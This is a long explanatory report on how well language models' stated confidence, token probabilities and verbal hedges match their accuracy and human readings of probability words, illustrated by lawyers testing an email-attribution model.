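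Tian and colleagues found that newer chat models could do this without special training. On trivia questions, the ECE of GPT-4's stated numbers was 0.024, compared with 0.078 when confidence was measured by agreement across ten answers. Stated numbers were usually better calibrated for ChatGPT and Claude 2 as well, though the older Claude 1's were worse on science questions. Asking for several guesses before the probabilities often helped. With four guesses instead of one, ChatGPT's ECE on science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065, perhaps because listing alternatives makes the first guess look less certain. For these commercial models, the study estimated internal confidence from repeated answers, because token probabilities were generally unavailable. This limits its support for the claim, for which it is often cited, that stated confidence is better calibrated than internal confidence.

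### How native speakers read a model's hedges

Most of this work was in English. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) covered seven languages and compared all four sources. The researchers first measured how native speakers interpret hedges. GPT-5 mini wrote answers to multiple-choice questions at several levels of certainty, and the researchers chose 80 answers per language. Ten native speakers of each language then gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to each answer. After excluding speakers who failed attention checks, the researchers had roughly 5,000 judgments.

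| Language | Speakers kept | Average range, all hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10 | 47–69% |
| Chinese | 8 | 41–66% |
| Hindi | 7 | 39–68% |
| English | 10 | 39–61% |
| French | 10 | 37–63% |
| German | 10 | 37–61% |
| Japanese | 9 | 34–60% |

Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high probabilities to the least certain answers, and Japanese speakers gave relatively low probabilities to the most certain ones. Some of these differences may come from the phrases rather than the speakers, because GPT-5 mini wrote new hedges in each language instead of translating one set. The attention checks excluded people who put the minimum for a high-certainty phrase below 40% or the maximum for a low-certainty phrase above 60%. A few of them may have meant those answers, so the results may also understate disagreement.

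For each hedge, the researchers fitted a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its average is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A Beta distribution with parameters 17 and 3 has an average of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.08, while one with parameters 3.4 and 0.6 has the same average but twice the spread, so it suits a vaguer phrase. If speaker $i$ gives a range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, and $F$ is the share of the curve below a given point, the fit chooses the parameters that maximise

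$$\sum_i \log\big(F(u_i) - F(l_i)\big)$$

This fitting method gives a curve a higher score the more of its area falls inside every speaker's range. If three people answer 60–90%, 70–95% and 75–100%, a narrow spike at 80% lies inside all three ranges and gets a perfect score, even though each person thought the phrase was vague. The fitted spread can therefore understate vagueness when people's ranges overlap.

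When speakers disagree about a hedge, a single curve may not match any speaker's view. For about 11% of the hedges, the ranges fell into separate groups, usually because of one unusual answer. In Japanese the figure was 25%, and some of those splits were real disagreements over double hedges, such as a phrase meaning "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now". Some speakers rated these near zero and others rated them low to moderate.

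To convert new hedges into probabilities, the researchers built a program that finds the most similar phrases in their data and averages their values. Its estimates of a hedge's mean probability were off by 7.5 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to tell "probably" from "almost certainly", but the error is larger than the gap between 0.85 and the 0.91 conviction threshold that follows from Blackstone's ratio.

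### Ranking the four sources

Terranova and colleagues then gave 23 open models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten answers, then hedges, then stated numbers. The stated numbers clustered on multiples of five, and some were below 25%, which makes no sense for the most likely of four options.

English had the best calibration, and its advantage in ECE was statistically significant over every other language except French. The models also answered more questions correctly in English, but that did not explain the whole gap. Calibration still differed by language after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, particularly with hedges. Testing the document-review model on English emails would therefore reveal little about how well calibrated its figures are for Japanese ones.

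The ranking changed when five of the models had to answer without seeing the options. Hedges then had an ECE of 0.490, and the average token probability had an ECE of 0.537. The models were right only about a quarter of the time, and both sources had worse Brier scores than always answering 0.5 would give, so neither is usable. Token probabilities fail here because they mostly measure how predictable the wording is. The researchers did not test agreement or stated numbers on these questions, so the best source for free text remains unknown.

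Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the choice of source. Asking for a hedge in the same prompt, with examples, raised the ECE of the letter probabilities from 0.11 to 0.28. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* held answers from five open models fixed and measured the answers' token probabilities after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The choice of prompt changed whether token probabilities or stated numbers were better calibrated in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. So a threshold that works with one prompt may fail with another, even for the same model.

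Stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether an answer supplied by someone else is correct. When the same researchers gave the models a correct answer and a plausible wrong one to the same question, stated confidence was only 5.6 points higher for the correct answer on average, and in 22% of pairs it was lower. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that chat models are more confident in an answer when it is their own than when the prompt attributes it to the user. A lawyer who asks "How sure are you that the employee sent this?" may therefore get a different figure from one who lets the model name the sender first.

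For the email, I am inclined to trust the letter method most because there are only a few possible senders. If the vendor withholds token probabilities, the lawyers could instead ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. Either figure needs checking with the prompt the lawyers will use on the disputed email.

### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a base model, which predicts text, into an assistant that follows requests. Terranova and colleagues found that after tuning, token probabilities and agreement were generally better at separating right answers from wrong ones but less well calibrated. They also found that hedges and stated numbers became better calibrated, partly because a tuned model is better at following the request to give them.

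Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why agreement among a base model's answers is well calibrated. Training penalises the model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. Suppose that when 70% of its answers to a question agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then reduce its penalty by moving some probability away from its majority answers. Training should find that improvement if it is easy to learn, and it is easy to learn only if the model has some internal estimate, before it writes the first word, of how its answers will divide. The link between calibration and the lack of such easy improvements is a theorem, but the idea that training finds them is a plausible assumption supported by partial proofs.

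Their experiments fit this account. With 50 sampled answers per question, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including very small ones, but many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Among three versions of one model, the base version and a version tuned only by imitating example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on people's preferences between answers was not. Preference training favours whichever answer people like best, so it doesn't stop the model from putting nearly all its probability on that answer.

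Step-by-step reasoning can also make a model miscalibrated, because the model can't predict its final answer before working it out. When base models reasoned before answering school mathematics questions, their majority answer was almost always right, but the majority was often weak, so agreement understated their accuracy. If the document-review model is a tuned assistant that reasons before answering, and 17 of its 20 answers match, the probability that this answer is correct could be much higher or much lower than 0.85.

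### Current frontier models

The strongest recent models can be well calibrated on a suitable test. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' *ConfidenceBench*, the best Brier score was 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the top two models, was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, but did slightly worse at high effort, with 0.121. Newer models weren't always better, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among the most recent Google models in the study, had the worst score, 0.367.

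Results are worse when models search documents, which is closer to the lawyers' task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models 41 questions about invented financial records, first with only the relevant files and then with those files buried among irrelevant ones. With the files buried, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 26 answers a confidence between 80 and 89, averaging 85, but only 17 (65%) were right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly every answer a confidence of at least 90. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98 in both conditions, but only 83% were right with the relevant files alone and 81% with the irrelevant files included.

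These figures probably exaggerate the overconfidence. Sánchez found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their format, for example "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers with buried files came with a confidence of 80 or more. Provisional regrading lowered that share to about half, which still left many confident errors.

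Overconfidence was far greater on unsolved mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. After the researchers removed unsuitable ones, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Of the eight problems it put between 80% and 89%, it solved three. The forecasts were far too high to use as probabilities, but they still had some value for choosing problems, because a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. Forecasting success before an attempt differs from rating a finished answer, so we shouldn't assume the same gap for the email.

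### Why a good average is not enough

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be unreliable in the cases where a court would act. Suppose the document-review model makes 1,000 attributions. It rates 950 of them below 0.9 and is perfectly calibrated on those. It rates the other 50 at 0.95, but only 40 are correct. The ECE is 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.0075, which looks excellent. A prosecutor who used only attributions above 0.91 would be relying on those 50, one in five of which names the wrong person.

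So the lawyers need to test the attributions that the model rates above the threshold. A threshold of 0.91 allows an error rate of about 9%. If the true error rate is $e$ and the test cases are independent, the chance of getting $n$ cases right in a row is $(1-e)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below $e$, that chance must be no more than 5%:

$$(1-e)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)}$$

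| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 32 | 51 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The 95% means that a model with an error rate of 9% or more would get 32 out of 32 right at most one time in 20. Good models can also fail this test. A model with a true error rate of 5% has only a 19% chance of getting all 32 right, so the lawyers should plan for a larger test that allows a few errors. They also have to set the threshold before the test. If they see the results and then raise it until the errors disappear, the calculation no longer holds.

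Few published tests have enough cases in the range that matters. Khaitan and colleagues had one problem at 0.9 and none above it. Sánchez checked 25 answers the grader had accepted, found no mistakes, and noted that an error rate of up to roughly 13% was still possible.

The civil standard is much easier to test. Five correct attributions in a row are enough to show that the error rate is below 50%. Suppose the lawyers find 20 old emails that the model rates at about 0.85, and the model is right on 17 of them. The 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from 64% to 95%, which is above the civil threshold but too wide to show whether the model meets the higher ones. With 170 right out of 200, the interval narrows to 79–89%. That is above the judges' average of about 75% for clear and convincing evidence, and it rules out 0.91.

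### Cases unlike the test, and cases without answers

All these calculations assume that the disputed case resembles the tested ones. If it doesn't, adding more test cases like the old ones won't help. One experiment in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* measured confidence by averaging the numbers a model stated across matching answers. The ECE was 17.6 percentage points on questions like those in the model's training and 30.5 on different ones. Training for calibration cut the errors to 9.7 and 18.2, so the error on unfamiliar questions was still almost twice as large. Unfamiliar questions can lead to either overconfidence or underconfidence. GPT-3 became underconfident in Lin and colleagues' experiment because the new questions with several correct answers were easier for it than the ones it had trained on.

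Contested cases are likely to differ from test cases because lawyers test the model on old emails whose sender is known, either because someone admitted sending them or because a record settled the matter. Neither has happened with the disputed email. Someone may even have imitated the employee's style, which few ordinary emails involve. Thirty-two test emails from one conversation between the same two people also provide much less evidence than 32 from separate conversations, because they aren't independent.

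Verdicts are a poor substitute for known answers. By scoring the model against past judgments, the lawyers learn how often it agrees with courts, including when the courts were wrong. Asking other companies' models doesn't solve this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Sánchez compared which questions pairs of models got right and found an average correlation of 0.43, or 0.21 after provisional regrading. Five models that agree about the employee are therefore weaker evidence than five independent witnesses of the same accuracy.

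Nakkiran and colleagues' theory suggests a way to check a model's calibration without knowing the correct answers. They trained a small add-on to predict, before a model wrote any answers, how those answers would divide. Among a family of base models, those whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. But the theory covers base models on familiar kinds of questions, so it doesn't show that the check would work for a tuned assistant in an unusual lawsuit.

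The lawyers' best option is probably to make the test resemble the dispute. They could look for emails whose authorship was disputed until login records settled it, hide those records from the model, and include senders who tried to write like someone else. If the model made no errors on 32 such emails rated above 0.91, that would be good evidence of its reliability in disputes that records can resolve. Applying that result to an email with no surviving record assumes the model is as reliable there, and the employee's lawyers would be entitled to challenge that assumption.

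## Testing what probability words mean to a model

Even a sound estimate of 0.85 can mislead a court if the model expresses it in words that readers associate with a different number. Researchers have therefore asked language models, as psychologists ask people, what number each probability word stands for. On average, the better models answer much as people do, but this doesn't establish that they use the words that way when they write.

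### The word-to-number test

A researcher gives the model a word such as "likely", asks for a number from 0 to 100, and compares the answer with the numbers people give for the same word. Several choices in how the test is designed can change the result.

Presenting a probability word by itself keeps context from affecting the model's answer. A sentence is closer to ordinary use, but the model may then rate the event instead of the word. For example, if someone says it is "possible" that Paris is the capital of France, the model may answer 100% because Paris is the capital, whatever probability the speaker meant to convey. A researcher who uses sentences therefore also has to decide whether to ask how likely the event is or how likely the speaker thinks it is.

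Some researchers ask only for a number, while others also ask for an explanation. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tried both on 19 models. Asking for explanations made most models' repeated answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. It also caused new mistakes, even though the prompt defined 0, 50 and 100. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes rated "impossible" at 50, and at least once at 90, when it had to explain its answer. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, rated "almost certain" at 1 because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt. A strange average can therefore mean that the model misunderstood the task rather than the word.

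How closely a model matches people also depends on the human benchmark. A model that puts "likely" at 75% matches the median in Kucharski's online quiz, but is 21 percentage points above the average for American readers of climate reports in Budescu's study.

### GPT-4 in a coordination game

*Use of Probabilistic Phrases in a Coordination Game* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2023), an early test, treated communicating a probability as a two-player game. The first player has a probability and picks a phrase for it, and the second sees only the phrase and guesses the probability. If the first player has 63% and says "likely", and the second guesses 70%, the error is 7 points. The study tested only the second player's task, giving 23 phrases to 50 people at New York University and to GPT-4. Half the people imagined a doctor describing the chance of a headache as a side effect, the other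 half imagined a financial consultant describing the chance that investments would rise, and GPT-4 did both.

The researchers measured how far each person was from the others with a score called discordance. If $x_i$ is the list of person $i$'s 23 answers, the score is the sum of squared distances to everyone else's list:

$$D_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

GPT-4's discordance was below the median person's in both settings. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another.

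That standard is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose people's answers for a phrase have a variance of $\sigma^2$. The squared gap between two random people averages $2\sigma^2$, because both vary. If a model always gives the same answer, $b$ points from the group's average, its squared gap to a random person averages $\sigma^2 + b^2$. The model therefore does as well as a typical person as long as $b$ is no larger than $\sigma$. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a model could be 10 points from the group's average on every phrase and still pass.

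GPT-4's answers were systematically more extreme than people's. According to the line the researchers fitted to the medical answers, when GPT-4 put a phrase at 10%, people put it at about 20%, and when GPT-4 put one at 90%, people put it at about 86%.

Two of GPT-4's answers were far from people's. When "low risk" described the chance that investments would rise, GPT-4 took it to mean 85%. It explained that a low-risk investment will probably do well, which is reasonable but misreads the phrase. It also put "not certain" at 95% in the medical setting but 50% in the financial one. The 95% did not recur when the researchers ran the medical questions four more times, so a single answer per word is not a reliable measure of what the word means to a model.

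### Seventeen words in sentences

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. They put 17 probability words into short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us", then asked each model how probable the event was. They compared the answers with a survey in which 123 people had put numbers on the same words, though not in those sentences. These details come from the 2024 preprint. The journal *npj Complexity* has since published the study, according to the USC Information Sciences Institute, where Kejriwal works.

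GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's for 11 of the 17 words, and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4's median matched people's exactly for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but was 10 points away for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance", and 15 points away for "likely". GPT-3.5 was generally closer to people than GPT-4, although GPT-4 was the more capable model.

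Changing "he" to "she" in the sentences made almost no difference, but changing the language sometimes did. When the researchers asked in Chinese instead of English, the median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 for GPT-3.5. One possible reason is that *huaiyi*, a common Chinese verb for "doubt", can also mean "suspect", which implies that the event is likely rather than unlikely. A company that translates its model's reports into other languages could have the same problem.

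### Eleven words on their own

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 words expressed, giving the words without context and repeating each question ten times. They compared the answers with the average meanings that Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 studies of people. Averaged across the models, the answers put the words in the same order as people did, and the values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were almost exactly the same as people's.

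The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The models' figure may reflect a common reading of the word rather than a misunderstanding, because people don't agree on what it means. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites findings that people use it for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

Apart from the three fixed points, the models tended to give higher numbers than people. Pairs of opposites make the size of this shift easy to see. If "likely" and "unlikely" were mirror images, their numbers would add up to 100. For people the total is well below 100, because they give negative words more force than positive ones. The models come closer to 100. Half the difference between the two totals is the average upward shift for the words in the pair:

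| Pair of opposites | People's total | Models' total | Average shift per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible, certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| Very unlikely, very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
| Improbable, probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
| Unlikely, likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |

The results show a significant upward shift for positive words as well as negative ones, although the abstract singles out the negative words. The extra shift for negative words averaged only 2.1 points, and the researchers call it suggestive rather than established.

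The benchmark dates from 1990, which may explain some of the shift. In Kucharski's much later quiz, the average answers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 92, which removes more than half of the gap for that pair. But the averages for "probable" and "improbable" add up to only 85, so the models still look high for those words. However, Maloney and colleagues' participants gave low-probability phrases higher numbers than GPT-4 did.

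If the shift is real, a model that writes "unlikely" for a 20% chance will leave a typical reader thinking of about 15%. That reader would be too reassured about a side effect, or too pessimistic about a patient's recovery.

### Why the two studies sound opposed

Petridis and colleagues write that models track the human benchmark "with surprising fidelity". Kejriwal, writing in Fortune (2026) about his group's study, said that models "often fail to align with humans" when they communicate uncertainty. An article from his university's engineering school, USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), put it more strongly in its headline and said that chatbots mean 80% by "likely" while people hear 65%.

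The measurements are mostly compatible, and either group's results could support the other's main conclusion. Both found close agreement at even odds and near certainty, and larger gaps for ordinary words such as "likely" and "unlikely". Tang and colleagues counted every word for which they could detect a difference from people, even a small one. For "probable", GPT-3.5 was only 5 points from people's median, but the difference was statistically significant. Petridis and colleagues looked at how closely the whole curve followed people's, and also found significant differences.

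The conclusions also differ because the word lists and benchmarks differ. Three of the 11 bare words have meanings nearly fixed by definition, which helps the curves match. The list of 17 includes phrases such as "we doubt" and "we believe", which don't name a probability. The 80% in the headline is 15 points above the 65% from the survey of 123 people, but only 10 above the most common answer among Wark's intelligence analysts and 5 above the median in Kucharski's quiz.

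A real difference may remain, because the earlier study's 15-point shift for "likely" is much larger than the later study's average shift of about 5 points for "likely" and "unlikely". The later study used newer models, presented the words alone and used a different benchmark. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is impossible to tell which of them accounts for the smaller shift.

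A gap of 5 or 10 points is no larger than the differences between people, but it can matter more in a widely used model. Individual differences partly cancel out across many writers, whereas the model repeats the same shift in every report. However, a consistent shift is easier to measure and correct.

### From a number to a word and back

The document-review model has to turn 0.85 into a word for its readers, and the word-to-number test doesn't cover that step. Petridis and colleagues tested both directions. They gave a model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. The roundtrip error is the gap between the two numbers.

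Suppose the document-review model gets the number 85 and answers "very likely". Asked afresh what "very likely" means, it answers 90. The roundtrip error for this trial is

$$|85 - 90| = 5 \text{ points}$$

Each model went through 150 such trials, five for each of 30 random numbers, and the researchers averaged the errors.

A model that ignored the number and always ended at 50 would be off by 25 points on average, because that is the average distance between 50 and a random number from 0 to 100. An average error of 25 or more is therefore no better than ignoring the number.

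Even a perfectly consistent model would make some errors, because it has a limited stock of words. If it only ever returns $k$ different numbers, the best it can do is divide the scale into $k$ equal bands and return the middle of each. Each band is $100/k$ points wide, and a random number within it is on average a quarter of that width from the middle, so the lowest possible error is

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{100}{k} = \frac{25}{k}$$

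With 15 different numbers, that is 1.7 points. The constant answer of 50 is the case where $k$ is 1.

| Model | Different numbers returned | Lowest possible error | Average roundtrip error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.47 | 4.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.67 | 8.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
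| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 |
| Always 50 | 1 | 25 | 25 |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest error of the 19 models and Llama3-8B the highest. Twelve models had an average error under 9 points, which is small enough to distinguish "likely" from "almost certain". GPT-5.4 nano, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B did not beat the constant answer. This does not show that they did worse than it, because with only 30 starting numbers the constant answer's score could easily be two or three points away from 25.

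GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen-14B had high average errors, but their final numbers were still clearly related to the starting numbers. Mistral-7B's answers were not distinguishable from chance. GPT-5.4 nano, which put "impossible" at 90 when asked to explain itself, may sometimes have reversed the scale here too. A single 90 that comes back as 10 adds an error of 80, which would outweigh many accurate trials in the average.

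Smaller models generally did worse than larger ones from the same company. If a vendor switched the document-review model to a smaller version to save money, the new model's words could therefore match its probabilities less closely, even if it attributed just as many emails correctly.

A low roundtrip error means that a model is consistent with itself, but not that it agrees with people. A model that wrote "unlikely" for 85 and read "unlikely" as 85 would have no roundtrip error, but it would mislead readers. People can also understand a model's phrase correctly when the model itself misreads it. In the trial above, the model was 5 points off, but Mosteller and Youtz's rule for "very" predicts that a typical reader would take "very likely" to mean about 85%, which was the original number. To find out what number a judge would recover, the lawyers need people to do the second half of the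 trial, as in Maloney and colleagues' full game, with the model as the first player.

### When the model has its own opinion

Lawyers also use models to interpret other people's hedges. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can estimate a speaker's certainty without the model's own probability for the claim affecting the estimate. They used sentences in which a named person believes that something is, for example, "likely" to be true, and asked for the probability from that person's point of view.

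The study first used statements that nobody could check, such as that a woman's boss has two pets. Ninety-four people gave numbers for 14 expressions, and each model's score was the share of people who had given the same number as the model. Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than the average person. Like discordance, this score favours whoever gives the most typical answer, and the models' answers varied much less than people's. A model that is a good guide to how readers in general understand "likely" can therefore still be a poor guide to how far one judge may differ from another.

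The researchers then switched to general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. The question is only about what the speaker believes, so a statement's truth should make no difference. But the six best models rated the same expressions 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false. Truth affected people's ratings too, but much less. For "possible", the models' gap was 49.5 points.

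If 49.5 is an average over the same six models, "possible", the vaguest word, accounts for about half of the overall gap, and the other 13 expressions average a little under 4 points each. All but one of the models also showed a significant gap on a separate set of 400 science statements, ranging from about 6 to 17 points. The gap persisted when the researchers allowed for randomness in the models' answers, at about 11 points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4.

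The same thing happened in ordinary writing. The researchers asked ChatGPT for headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists considered something "probable". For the claim that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the false claim that early vaccination increases the chance of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The weaker headline is defensible because it does less to spread a falsehood, but it reports the passage less faithfully, and a court needs a faithful report of what a witness said.

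Suppose a document-review model estimates from writing style that there is a 0.85 probability that the employee sent the disputed email. In another email, a colleague wrote that this was "possible". Because of its own estimate, the model might interpret "possible" as a fairly high probability and then treat the colleague's remark as further support, which would count that estimate twice.

It is unclear whether newer models still do this. Petridis and colleagues used bare words to keep beliefs about statements out of their test, so their results for newer models don't answer this question. The closest recent evidence is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which five models paraphrased or simplified sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the new versions expressed a different degree of certainty from the original.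 Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical text repeatedly, the share of sentences whose certainty it had raised grew from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. Instructions in the prompt reduced the changes but did not eliminate them. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version sounded more certain. It agreed with the average view of 129 people more closely than a typical one of those people did, though they often disagreed with each other.

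These figures show how often the certainty changed, but not why. A model might state a finding more strongly because it treats the finding as true, or because a sentence without hedges is shorter and sounds more like news. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test current models as the 2024 experiment did, attaching the same hedge to claims the models treat as true and to claims they treat as false.

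Models may have more trouble reporting the user's own beliefs than a third party's. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models of that time by telling them that someone held a false belief and then asking whether that person held it. The correct answer was always yes, and the models gave it 80.7% of the time when the believer was a third person, but only 54.4% of the time when it was the user. The test sentences contained no probability words, so it is only a guess that a model would find it harder to report "I think it's unlikely she sent it" when the lawyer using the model says it than when a witness does.

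### From isolated words to real answers

When a model answers 75 for "likely", it may only be repeating a figure found in many texts about the word. It could likewise recite the US intelligence scale without following it in its own reports. In a real answer, the model has to assess the evidence, estimate how uncertain its conclusion is and then choose a word, without being given a number to translate. It can go wrong at any of these steps even if it can define every probability word correctly.

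Tang and colleagues tested part of this process with GPT-4. In one question, they listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked how likely it was that the next one would be below 99. Twelve of the 20 were, so a reasonable estimate is 60%. GPT-4 had to choose between "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" and "almost certainly not". Over many such questions, it did better than chance, but far from perfectly on most of the four measures. One measure was whether its words stayed in order as the probability changed. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly on this, but only because it kept choosing the same word, so there was no order to get wrong. Asking it to reason step by step helped on just one measure.

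GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may well do better at this. But this test supplies evidence from which the probability is easy to calculate. The disputed email doesn't, and a model's "very likely" about it could be much less reliable than its definition of the phrase. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, looked at how often GPT-4o answered one set of science questions correctly. They estimated that its "very likely" corresponded to a probability of only about 36%, while people take the phrase to mean 85%.

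## Making a model's hedges match its confidence

If the probability is known and the scale is agreed, a simple program can look up the matching word without error. But in most answers nobody has extracted a probability, so the model has to choose its own hedges. Researchers have tested how well models do this and tried several ways to improve it.

### Wording a known forecast

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models the easier version of the task, in which the probability comes from another system. They simulated 100 forecasts by combining ten probabilities, from 0.05 to 0.95, with ten levels of precision. For each forecast, the model was given 100 numbers scattered around the probability and had to choose one of the IPCC's seven likelihood terms and one of seven phrases for the forecast's uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely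 uncertain".

The researchers set every forecast in six contexts, including floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations. They used ten temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its tokens, and repeated each combination ten times. Each model worded 60,000 forecasts in total.

"Consistent" in the title means that a model usually chose the same words when it saw the same forecast again. "Miscalibrated" has an unusual meaning here, because the score tests whether the words are in the right order and whether the model uses the whole scale:

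$$\text{score} = \frac{J}{J_{\max}} \times \frac{\ln g}{\ln 7}$$

$J_{\max}$ is the number of pairs of forecasts that the model described with different words. $J$ is the number of those pairs in which the stronger word went to the higher probability, with a tie counting as half. The other factor lowers the score if the model used only some of the seven words, where $g$ is the number it used.

A model can get a perfect score and still mislead its readers. Suppose it uses "likely" for 0.45, "very likely" for 0.55 and "virtually certain" for everything from 0.65 upwards, with the other four terms in order for lower probabilities. It gets a perfect score because the terms are in the right order, but the IPCC reserves "virtually certain" for 99% and above. Low scores are also hard to interpret. A model that uses only two terms, in perfect order, gets 0.36, while one that picks from all seven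 at random gets about 0.5.

| Model | Score for likelihood | Score for uncertainty | Consistency for likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Llama3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
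| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

For likelihood, the paper's title doesn't describe GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model tested. The researchers also compared each word with the midpoint of its published range, which is closer to what a reader would want to know. GPT-5.4 was off by 0.08 on average, and the other reported models were off by 0.24 to 0.41. A model that always answered "about as likely as not" would be off by about 0.25, so most of the others did no better.

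The low scores for uncertainty are less convincing. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, close to what a model would get by using only two phrases in perfect order. The researchers found that all the models kept to a few moderate phrases, which may have been reasonable. For forecasts centred on 0.85, the numbers in the prompt typically lay about 5 percentage points from their average in the least precise case and 1 point in the most precise. Few people would call either forecast "completely uncertain", yet a model that never uses the phrase loses marks. When the researchers scored the phrases against the actual spread of the numbers, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. They acknowledge that their scoring may penalise appropriate restraint.

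The weaker models seem to struggle with choosing words rather than with statistics. No model improved when the prompt included each forecast's probability and precision. So giving a small model a probability of 0.85 doesn't ensure that it will pick a suitable word, and a lookup table is safer.

### Faithful and calibrated hedging

A model's hedges are faithful if they match its internal confidence and calibrated if they match how often it is right. Hedges can have either property without the other.

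Suppose a model answers 100 trivia questions. On 50 of them, it gives the same answer every time, and 45 of those answers are right. On the other 50, its most common answer comes up only half the time, and 25 of those answers are right. If it labels every answer "likely", and readers take that to mean 70%, its hedging is calibrated, because 70 of the 100 answers are right. But its hedging isn't faithful, because the same word covers answers the model always gives and answers it gives half the time.

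Suppose the model uses "almost certainly" for steady answers and "there's an even chance" for wavering ones, but only 30 of the 50 steady answers are right. This hedging is faithful, but anyone who relies on "almost certainly" will be wrong 40% of the time.

A court cares about the chance of error, so it needs calibrated hedges, which match how often the model is right. Faithful hedges, which match the model's internal confidence, are easier to produce because developers can measure how often the model's answers to a question agree without knowing which are right. How useful faithful hedges are to a court depends on how well calibrated that confidence is.

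### Training a model to hedge

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used a method they call faithful uncertainty tuning to train three small open models to match their hedges to their internal confidence, without showing them any correct answers. For each of 5,654 trivia questions, they sampled ten answers and checked how many of the other nine contradicted each one. If two of the nine contradict an answer, its internal confidence is 7/9, or 0.78, which they express as "quite likely". Another model then worked the hedge into the answer. They trained the original model on all ten answers, each with its own hedge, so it should still give each answer about as often as before.

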